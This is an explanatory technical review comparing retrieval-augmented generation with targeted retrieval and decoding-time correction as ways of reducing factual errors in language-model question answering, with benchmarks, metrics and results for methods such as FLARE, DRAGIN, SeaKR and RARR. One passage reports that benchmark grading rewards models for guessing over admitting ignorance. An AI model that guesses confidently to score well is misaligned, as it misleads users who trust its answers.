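# Retrieval augmentation versus inference-time correction as remedies for factual errors in question answering and summarisation

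## Factual errors and the points at which a system can correct them

Retrieval augmentation and inference-time correction are two families of methods for reducing false statements in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools. This output is fluent and often correct, but its false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations, have the same even tone as the rest.

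A developer who does not want to retrain the model has three broad options. The system can fetch documents and give them to the model before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It can let the model write, and look up evidence only for the statements that seem doubtful. Or it can change how the model picks its words, without fetching any documents. How well each option works depends a good deal on why the model made the error.

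### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product:

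p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

This product of token probabilities does not measure whether a text is true. The model learns the probabilities by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, and a wrong year fits the sentence "She died in …" just as smoothly as the right one.

Cleaner training data would help, but it would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this for base models, meaning models straight out of their first round of training. Their argument turns writing into sorting. Mix true statements with an equal number of plausible errors, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Some share of the statements will land on the wrong side. The rate at which the model writes errors is then at least about double that share:

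error rate ≥ 2 · (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, for example, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in the data separates the right date from the others. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

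Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but often does not. Kalai and colleagues blame grading, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

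In the birthday case the model lacks the fact, but a model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, kept the questions that a model got right every time, and then altered the surrounding prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong. Some of the altered prompts contained planted mistakes, but answers also became wrong without them. Under a prompt that merely asked for factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

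Whether a model holds a fact or lacks it matters for the choice of remedy, because an instruction cannot supply a missing fact. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text", it repaired 9% to 51% of the errors on facts the models held, depending on model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked.

Models differ in how often each cause leads to errors. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version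 failed to encode 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98%, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first.

Those recall figures come from a strict test, in which failing one question out of four counts against the model. Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so models would surely lack more facts that are private or very recent. Still, the trend with size is steep. Small models often lack the fact, while the strongest ones mostly have it but fail to recall it. This difference is awkward for the field, which runs most of its controlled comparisons on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

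Many recall failures happen at a single step. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a wrong first token commits the model to a wrong answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. It is a probe rather than a remedy, because supplying the cue requires knowing the answer, and the cue also gives some of the answer away. But the results bear on any method that works by changing token choice. The cue fixed about two-thirds of the errors where the correct first token had ranked between second and fifth among the model's candidates, but fewer than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

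The remaining cause of factual errors is misreading the retrieved documents. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a question-answering system of the kind companies use and catalogued its errors. When asked which of two firms had cut its liabilities more, the model picked the right firm but added two numbers from the documents and reported $50 million instead of $30 million. When asked what sentences two defendants received, it gave one correctly but reported a right of appeal instead of the other sentence.

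Models can also rely on parametric knowledge, the information stored in their weights, instead of the supplied text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work on logical inference in which models' answers depended on whether a conclusion had appeared in their training data rather than on the premise in the prompt. Retrieving more text does not obviously help here, and it can make answers worse. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York led the model to describe a company as listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the documents did not name an exchange.

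*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) both group the causes of errors by data, training and inference. This grouping suits a developer who can still change the training. For someone choosing a remedy for a finished model, it is more useful to ask what knowledge the model holds and what text it received.

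### False statements and unsupported statements

A factual error is a false statement about the world. An unfaithful statement is one that the supplied text does not support, whether or not it is true. In examples from Huang and colleagues, a model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone makes a factual error, whether or not it was given a document. A model is unfaithful if it summarises a passage tracing the Nile to the Great Lakes region by saying that the river rises in "mountain ranges".

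The Nile summary is both unfaithful to its article and false, but a summary can have one fault without the other. Adding a correct date from outside the article makes a summary unfaithful even though the date is true. A summary that repeats the article's own mistake is false but still faithful. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues also show that "hallucination" was first used in machine translation for output unrelated to the source, and only later came to cover falsehood in general.

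The choice of standard can affect measured error rates more than the choice of method does. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 model answers as factually correct or not, then had other models judge the same answers against short reference answers. When asked to judge faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the main human annotator had accepted. Many correct answers contained information that the reference lacked. When asked about factual correctness instead, the model flagged only 76 of the 499. A reported reduction in hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the graders applied.

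### One wrong date, three places to step in

Take an invented question about an invented opera: "When did the composer of *The Glass Harbour* die?" It is a multi-hop question, since the answer requires two facts, the name of the composer and the date of her death, and these probably sit in different documents. Suppose a model with no documents writes:

"*The Glass Harbour* is an opera by Marta Ilves, who was born in Tartu and died on 12 May 1931."

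Only the year is wrong; it should be 1937. Suppose a year is a single token, and at this step the model gave 1931 a probability of 0.40 and 1937 a probability of 0.35. Greedy decoding therefore chose 1931.

Retrieval augmentation supplies documents before the model writes anything. In its simplest form, naive RAG, the system searches once with the user's question and puts the top passages into the prompt. If they include a biography of Ilves, the model can copy the date of her death. But the question does not mention Ilves, so the search may return pages about the opera and nothing about her death.

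Targeted retrieval would begin once the model had drafted all or part of an answer. A trigger, such as the low probability of "1931", would mark that span as doubtful, and the system would search for the date of Marta Ilves's death, using the name that appears in the draft but not in the question. It would leave the correct parts of the sentence unchanged. This would work only if the trigger fired and the rest of the draft was correct. If the model had confidently named the wrong composer, the system would have looked up the wrong person's date of death.

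Decoding-time correction would act when the model chooses the year. It changes the scores of the candidate tokens, for example by contrasting the model's predictions with those of a weaker version or an earlier layer, to try to rank 1937 above 1931. This requires no search or documents, but the model must already have some information about the right date, because otherwise the new ranking only replaces one guess with another.

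"Inference" means running a trained model, so all three remedies, including retrieval, take place at inference time, and the usual contrast between retrieval and "inference-time" methods is imprecise. Here, inference-time correction means changing the model's own output, during generation or just afterwards, without retraining. Decoding-time correction is the kind that changes which tokens are chosen. Targeted retrieval belongs to both categories because it fetches text to repair a particular span.

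### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from open-domain question answering, in which the model gets a question but no document containing the answer. Four test sets consist mainly of questions about single facts.

- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymised Google queries, for which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, had annotators find answers on Wikipedia pages.
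- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, together with separately gathered evidence documents.
- In SQuAD, which *SQuAD* (2016) introduced, the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a given Wikipedia paragraph, though researchers can also withhold the paragraph.
- PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has 14,000 template questions built from the public database Wikidata, with Wikipedia page views as a measure of how obscure each subject is.

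Three more datasets are multi-hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions that draw on several Wikipedia documents. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA take two to four hops, with supporting facts in two to four paragraphs, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022). Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) worried that models could solve many existing multi-hop questions by shortcuts, so for *MuSiQue* they built 25,000 questions from single-hop ones, making one step depend on the answer to another.

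Unlike all of these, RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported spans marked. It therefore tests whether the text is faithful to those documents, not whether it is true.

### The scores

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

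F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "12 May 1937", the wrong answer "12 May 1931" shares two of its three words, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. The correct answer "She died on 12 May 1937" has precision 3/6 and recall 3/3, so its F1 is also 0.67. Both answers score zero on exact match.

Answer-inclusion accuracy, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses for PopQA, does distinguish them. It counts an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, so "either 12 May 1931 or 12 May 1937" would also pass. Word overlap is no more reliable on free-form answers. Valjakka and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, agreed with their human labels at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.81.

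For methods that must first find doubtful statements, the usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 50%. Sok and colleagues used the spread of the model's probabilities at the first answer token as a detector and got about 60% to 85% on English questions, depending on the model.

A good AUROC does not guarantee good corrections, because a system that intervenes will sometimes make a right answer wrong. Net gain measures the resulting change in accuracy. It is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers broken, divided by the total number of answers. A method that fixes 60 answers and breaks 10 in a set of 500 has a net gain of (60 − 10)/500, or 10 percentage points.

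## The case for fetching documents before the model answers

A model cannot state a fact it never learned, except by luck. If its training data never mentioned Marta Ilves, the composer in the opera example, changing how it picks its words will not produce the date of her death. Extra computation does not help much either. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

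Retrieved documents help whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Because they arrive before the model starts its answer, the system also does not need to identify which of its statements are wrong, which targeted retrieval requires.

Developers can also update a system's answers by replacing its documents, without retraining the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, and asked about 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between those dates. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the indexes swapped, it named 12% and 4%. Because the answers depend on the documents, mistakes in the documents would also appear in the answers.

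Finally, a system that retrieves documents can show the passage it used next to the answer, so the reader can check the answer against it. Readers can't check a fact stored in a model's weights this way.

### From a collection to a prompt

*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, Shravya and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prepare a document collection for naive RAG. The developer first splits the collection into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The developer stores these vectors in a searchable index.

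When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and finds the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. It puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They scored a passage z for a question x by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

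score(x, z) = q(x) · d(z)

Here q and d are the encoders for questions and passages. Comparing a question with all 21 million vectors would be slow, so the index uses an approximate search that examines only some of them.

### Keyword search and dense retrieval

Search by vectors is called dense retrieval. The older alternative is keyword search, usually with a formula named BM25, which adds up a score for each word t that the question and the passage share:

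score(x, z) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, z) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, z) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |z| / avg))

IDF(t) is large for words that occur in few passages, so "Ilves" counts for far more than "die". f(t, z) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and |z| / avg is the passage's length relative to the average. The constant k₁ controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. With k₁ = 1 and a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 1 × IDF, and a word that occurs ten times contributes only 1.82 × IDF.

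BM25 does not match synonyms such as "die" and "passed away", whereas a dense retriever can connect them. This matters for questions from people who have not seen the page that answers them, since they may word them differently. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval*, Wan, Jünger and colleagues (2026) searched 2.68 million Wikipedia paragraphs using questions from Natural Questions. BM25 ranked a correct paragraph first for 16% of the questions, and a current dense retriever did so for 46%.

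Dense retrieval is weak on names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which dense retrievers did far worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities, and did well mainly on entities that were common in their training data. *RPDR* (2026) suggests that this happens because many rare names differ by only a few letters and the retriever matches the common part, such as "John". When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained dense retriever with BM25, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but results improved slightly on a fact-checking task whose claims mostly concern named entities.

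### The original formula and today's practice

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages into one prompt. Their model read the question with each passage separately, and the system averaged the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the top k passages. The weight p(z | x) comes from the retriever's scores, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer y when the model reads only passage z. Suppose three passages have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model would give the correct answer with probability 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Then

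p(y | x) = 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61

If the retriever had reversed the weights, the same model reading the same passages would have reached only 0.21.

A second version takes this average at every token, so that different passages can supply different parts of an answer. In one example about Hemingway, the system drew on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. In both versions, the researchers trained the question encoder and the answering model together.

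The usual practice today is simpler. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) describes joining the top passages to the question in a single prompt. The model then computes p(y | x, z₁, …, z_k), without any retrieval weights and usually without joint training. This lets it combine facts, for example by taking the composer's name from one passage and her date of death from another. However, a bad passage in the prompt can change the answer completely, whereas in the weighted sum a passage with weight 0.1 can change the probability of an answer by at most 0.1.

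### Rare and well-known subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced PopQA, provides the classic evidence for retrieval. It compared how models answered questions about obscure and famous subjects, testing ten models with at least 1.3 billion parameters, the largest being versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each model answered alone and then with the top paragraph retrieved by BM25 or by Contriever, a dense retriever.

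Larger models did little better on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the strongest GPT-3 model got 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat that GPT-3 model on these questions when it was given a paragraph retrieved by Contriever.

Across the test set, adding the paragraph Contriever retrieved fixed 17% of the strongest GPT-3 model's answers and broke 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases it fixed and 14% of those it broke. For well-known subjects, retrieval made little difference or lowered accuracy, because the model could often answer correctly without it and a poor paragraph could lead to a wrong answer. The best system therefore retrieved only for subjects below a popularity threshold. Its accuracy was 46.5%, 5.3 points higher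 than that of any system that treated all questions alike.

Newer models still do worse on rare subjects than on well-known ones, but in the strongest models the main cause is failure to recall encoded facts rather than failure to encode them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed this recall gap but did not close it.

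A biography test, *ADAM* (2025), shows the same pattern in older models. GPT-4 scored about 65% on little-known people and over 90% on famous ones, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored barely 20% on the little-known and between 50% and 60% on the famous. Retrieval lifted most of the commercial models' scores above 95% and helped the small models most, though some of the gap remained.

The argument from missing facts is therefore weaker for a frontier model answering questions about Wikipedia, where retrieval competes with methods that improve recall.

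Retrieval also has difficulty with rare subjects. *RPDR* breaks down PopQA results by subject popularity. A 6-billion-parameter model with Contriever scored 39% on frequent subjects and 19% on the rarest, while a 20-billion-parameter model with BM25 scored 29% on both. Because the models differ, their absolute scores are not comparable, but BM25's equal score on both groups is consistent with its strength with names.

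### What the retriever, the reranker and the number of passages change

In *FlexRAG*, Zhang, Feng and Zhang (2025) varied one component of the system at a time. Their standard system used Contriever and Qwen2-7B, with ten passages in the prompt. Some tests added a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's results, to choose the best 10 of 100 passages. The table gives exact match in per cent.

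| System | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 59.0 | 39.1 | 62.6 |
| BM25 as retriever | 52.8 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| BGE M3 (dense) as retriever | 58.8 | 40.4 | 63.9 |
| With BGE reranker | 60.8 | 40.5 | 66.7 |
| With ColBERT v2 reranker | 60.5 | 37.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as answering model | 55.8 | 35.7 | 63.0 |

Replacing BM25 with BGE M3 added 10 points on Natural Questions and about 6 on each of the other datasets. Switching to another answering model of similar size changed the score by less than 4 points. The rerankers had smaller and less consistent effects, and one of them lowered the score on Natural Questions.

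Other studies also find that better ranking does not always improve answers. In *EncouRAGe* (2025), rerankers improved passage order almost everywhere but meaningfully improved answers on only two of four datasets. Wan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, the top five passages from several retrievers. On Natural Questions, their own retriever put a correct paragraph first for 65% of questions, compared with 46% for the dense retriever, but exact match rose only from 53.0% to 54.2%. A likely reason is that the prompt still includes a correct paragraph when it ranks third.

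Exact match reached 65.3% when the model was given exactly the right passages, so imperfect retrieval still lowered this model's score by about 12 points. A model can use its parametric knowledge to answer questions about public facts that the retriever misses, so Wan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that even the strongest model cannot make up for such misses. The much weaker system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. But a model usually has no parametric knowledge of a company's internal documents.

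The choice of retriever matters more when the model reads fewer passages. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a Llama-3-8B model read only the top two passages, and its F1 on Natural Questions ranged from 0.33 to 0.48 across three ranking methods. Adding passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but also adds irrelevant text. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tested two specialist scientific fields, accuracy was highest with three and five passages and fell beyond that.

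Prompt length can also be a constraint. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined HotpotQA under a fixed length budget. Even when the top five results included every document needed, trimming them to fit removed the answer in 27% of cases. Across all the tests, mean F1 was 0.60 when the answer text reached the model and 0.12 when it did not.

### One query for every claim

In naive RAG, the results of a single search have to support every claim in the answer. This works for a question about a single fact. A request for a short biography of Marta Ilves is harder, because the answer would cover her birth, teachers, premieres and death, and the evidence may be spread over many pages. The model has to fill any gaps from parametric knowledge or leave them unfilled.

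Dense retrieval has a geometric form of this problem because it represents the whole question as a single vector and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four dense retrievers on questions with several correct answers. All four did worse when the vectors of the needed documents were further apart.

There is also a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some query should rank exactly that set on top by a clear margin. Each set then needs a query vector of its own, well separated from the others, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many. If the scores must differ by at least 2γ, then

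d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million passages and γ = 0.1, sets of ten require at least 52 dimensions, and research models use up to about 4,000. The actual requirement may be higher than this lower bound. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly for small collections and extrapolated that 768 dimensions would suffice for every pair among up to 1.7 million passages. The Wikipedia index of Lewis and colleagues had 21 million. This is a worst case, because most of those pairs would never answer a real question. But dense models also failed on a test that Weller and colleagues built from simple statements about who likes what. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that BM25 found at least 94% of the relevant passages on that test.

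Dado and colleagues found that retrieval improved answers on average but made them worse for more than 30% of the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA. They measured quality by similarity to the reference answer, so some of these losses may be slight changes of wording. Distracting passages may explain others.

Developers can send several queries instead of one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) surveys methods that split a question into parts or reword it several times. Chen and colleagues trained a retriever to produce several query vectors. This improved results by a relative 4% and 21% on two datasets, and by more where the documents' vectors were far apart. But when one query depends on the answer to another, as in the opera example, the system cannot send them all at once.

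## The case for fetching evidence only for doubtful statements

The main argument for targeted retrieval is that a draft answer can supply search terms that the question lacks, such as the composer's name in the opera example.

A second argument is that most of a faulty draft is usually sound. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 texts from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged for unsupported content and split them into single claims. Of the 6,921 claims they could match to the human annotations, only 17% overlapped a span that annotators had marked as unsupported. The models wrote these texts from supplied documents, so a small model writing about obscure subjects from memory would probably do worse.

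Finally, retrieved documents can cause errors on questions the model would have answered correctly without them, as happened with GPT-3 on some PopQA questions. Retrieving evidence only for doubtful statements would avoid many of these errors, provided the system can identify those statements.

Methods of this kind differ in what triggers a search, what query they send and how much of the text they rewrite. FLARE, one of the earliest, shows how these three choices work together.

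### FLARE, sentence by sentence

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built FLARE on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. It produces an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the answer so far, without any documents.
2. The system looks at the probability the model gave to each token of the draft. If every probability is at least θ, the sentence stands.
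3. If any probability is below θ, the system builds a query. It either deletes all tokens with a probability below a second threshold, β, and searches with the rest of the sentence, or asks another model to write a question whose answer would be the doubtful span.
4. The system puts the retrieved passages into the prompt, and the model writes the sentence again. Passages from earlier searches drop out, so the prompt does not keep growing.

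Suppose a model drafts the sentence "*The Glass Harbour* is an opera by Marta Ilves, who was born in Tartu and died on 12 May 1931." It gives "Marta Ilves" a probability of 0.85, "Tartu" 0.72, "12 May" 0.66, "1931" 0.40, and every other token more than 0.9. With a search threshold of θ = 0.6, the low probability of "1931" triggers a search. With a masking threshold of β = 0.5, the query is the draft with only "1931" removed, so it keeps the composer's name and the words "died on 12 May". The alternative is to search with a question, "In what year did Marta Ilves die?" Either query should find her biography, and the model can then correct the year to 1937.

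Deleting the doubtful token keeps a wrong year out of the query, where it could retrieve pages about that year instead of the right one. But if the model had given "1931" a probability of 0.70, FLARE would have accepted the sentence with its error.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on up to 500 questions from each dataset. The table gives the exact match percentages they reported in 2023 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

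| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 |
| One search with the question | 39.4 |
| Search for every sentence, with the previous sentence as query | 39.0 |
| Search every 16 tokens, with the last 16 tokens as query | 43.2 |
| Split the question into sub-questions and search for each | 47.8 |
| FLARE | 51.0 |

FLARE beat a single search by 11.6 points. It beat splitting the question into sub-questions by only 3.2 points, or about 16 questions in 500, but splitting requires hand-written examples of sub-questions for each task.

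A single search is also weakest on multi-hop questions, and FLARE gained less on other tasks. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need long answers, FLARE scored 41.3%, compared with 40.0% for a single search. It brought no significant gain on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need in-depth answers.

The results on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need common sense, support the argument about harm. The model scored 72.9% without documents, 68.6% with a single search and 77.3% with FLARE. When Jiang and colleagues varied θ, accuracy on StrategyQA fell once the system retrieved documents for more than half of the sentences. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once the system did so for about 60% of them. Still, the best settings usually retrieved documents for 40% to 80% of sentences, so more than half of this model's text often counted as "doubtful".

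### When to search

A model can assign a low probability to a token even when the fact is not in doubt. For example, it may split probability between "an opera by" and "an opera composed by" when both are correct. Longer sentences are also more likely to trigger a needless search. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold for harmless reasons, a 30-token sentence would trigger one about 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45).

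DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, therefore weighs uncertainty by importance. It scores each token t as

score(t) = H(t) · a(t) · s(t)

and searches when the score of any token passes a threshold. H(t) is the entropy of the model's predictions at that point, −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. a(t) is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to t, a measure of how much the following text draws on it. s(t) is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words.

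If the candidates for the year had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the entropy would be about 1.25 (with natural logarithms). Multiplying this by an attention weight of 0.6 would give a score of 0.75. A word such as "opera", with the same entropy but an attention weight of 0.1, would score 0.125. With a threshold of 0.6, only the year would trigger a search.

SeaKR, from Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, does not rely on the probabilities of a single draft. The model writes 20 versions of the next step, and the system records the model's internal state, a long vector, at the end of each. If the model knows the answer, the 20 vectors should be similar. To measure this, SeaKR computes the determinant of their Gram matrix, the table of products between every pair of vectors. For two vectors of length 1 whose product is c, the determinant is

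1 · 1 − c · c = 1 − c²

The determinant is 0.02 for two nearly identical vectors (c = 0.99) and 0.75 for two dissimilar ones (c = 0.5), so a large determinant means disagreement and triggers a search. Because the comparison uses internal states, it should be less sensitive to wording than a comparison of the texts.

SeaKR uses the same measure to choose among passages. It puts each of the top three search results into the prompt separately and keeps the one that makes the model's internal states agree most. In one HotpotQA case, the question was whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer, and the model's draft gave Jodorowsky's birthday as 7 July 1929. The search engine's first result was an interview about film funding. SeaKR chose the second, which gave the correct date, 17 February. The risk of this kind of reranking is that a misleading passage could also make a model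 more certain.

Both papers tested Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia using BM25. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent. The last row is from Yao and colleagues, and the others are from Su and colleagues.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| One search with the question | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Search for every sentence | 18.9 | 21.4 |
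| DRAGIN | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| SeaKR | 30.2 | 27.9 |

FLARE scored slightly lower on this model than using no retrieval, so its success with GPT-3.5 did not carry over. DRAGIN did not win every comparison either. With the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, it scored 18.5% on IIRC, whose questions come with an incomplete passage, while a single search scored 19.6%.

SeaKR's lead over DRAGIN comes from several changes. In tests on 500 questions per dataset, searching at every step lowered its score from 31.4% to 29.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 27.4% to 26.8% on HotpotQA. Taking the search engine's first result, without reranking, lowered the scores to 29.2% and 26.2%. The benefit of skipping needless searches was thus at most a dozen questions in 500. Replacing the model with the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the score on 2WikiMultihopQA by 9.2 points.

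The trigger for retrieval matters less on single-fact questions, because the question usually contains everything a search needs. SeaKR and FLARE scored almost the same on Natural Questions, at 25.6% and 25.3%, although SeaKR scored clearly higher on SQuAD.

### What to search for

The evidence for better queries is stronger than the evidence for better timing. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the system ran a search for every sentence, so only the query differed. It scored 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA when the query was a draft of the next sentence, and 39.0% when it was the previous sentence, which is often about a different person or fact. Masking the low-confidence tokens in the draft added 2.2 points, bringing FLARE to 51.0%.

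DRAGIN builds its query from the words that the model attended to most when it wrote the doubtful token. These words can come from anywhere in the preceding text, and they stay in their original order. For the year of death, the query might be "Glass Harbour Marta Ilves died". With the same trigger and the 13-billion-parameter model, this query scored 31.4% on HotpotQA, against 26.2% for FLARE's query and 25.2% for the full text. Su and colleagues also found that BM25 beat a dense retriever by 5 points on the same dataset. Queries of this kind are mostly names and rare words, which suit keyword search.

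*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that edits finished text. It uses PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to list questions that cover every checkable point in a passage, and then retrieves evidence for each question. An automatic score measured how well the evidence supported the text. On answers to Natural Questions, editing with this evidence raised the score from 45.6 to 54.9, whereas using the whole passage as the query raised it only from 45.4 to 47.2.

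Searching with a question also keeps the draft's mistake out of the query. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches of any US state. Searching for that sentence found an article that made the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that ranked South Carolina first.

### How much to rewrite

FLARE replaces the whole sentence, including the parts that were right. DRAGIN keeps everything before the doubtful token, discards the rest and has the model continue using the new documents. Other systems revise the draft only after it is complete and are designed to change as little as possible.

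For each question in turn, RARR searches Google and picks the most relevant four-sentence extract. The model then generates the answer implied by the draft and the answer implied by the extract. If they disagree, the model identifies the span at fault and edits it, and the system rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or half the length of the text. RARR thus searches for evidence on every point and uses disagreement with the evidence only to decide whether to edit.

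In one case, a passage about an Indian pay commission dated the commission's report to 2016. RARR changed the year to 2015 and nothing else. EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences, cut the passage to one sentence that omitted the report's date.

In human judges' ratings of PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, RARR raised the share of sentences fully supported by evidence from 35% to 43%, and its edits kept the passage's original intent in 90% of cases. EFEC reached 48% but kept the intent in only 16% of cases. When the evidence already supported nearly all of a passage, RARR left it unedited 90% of the time.

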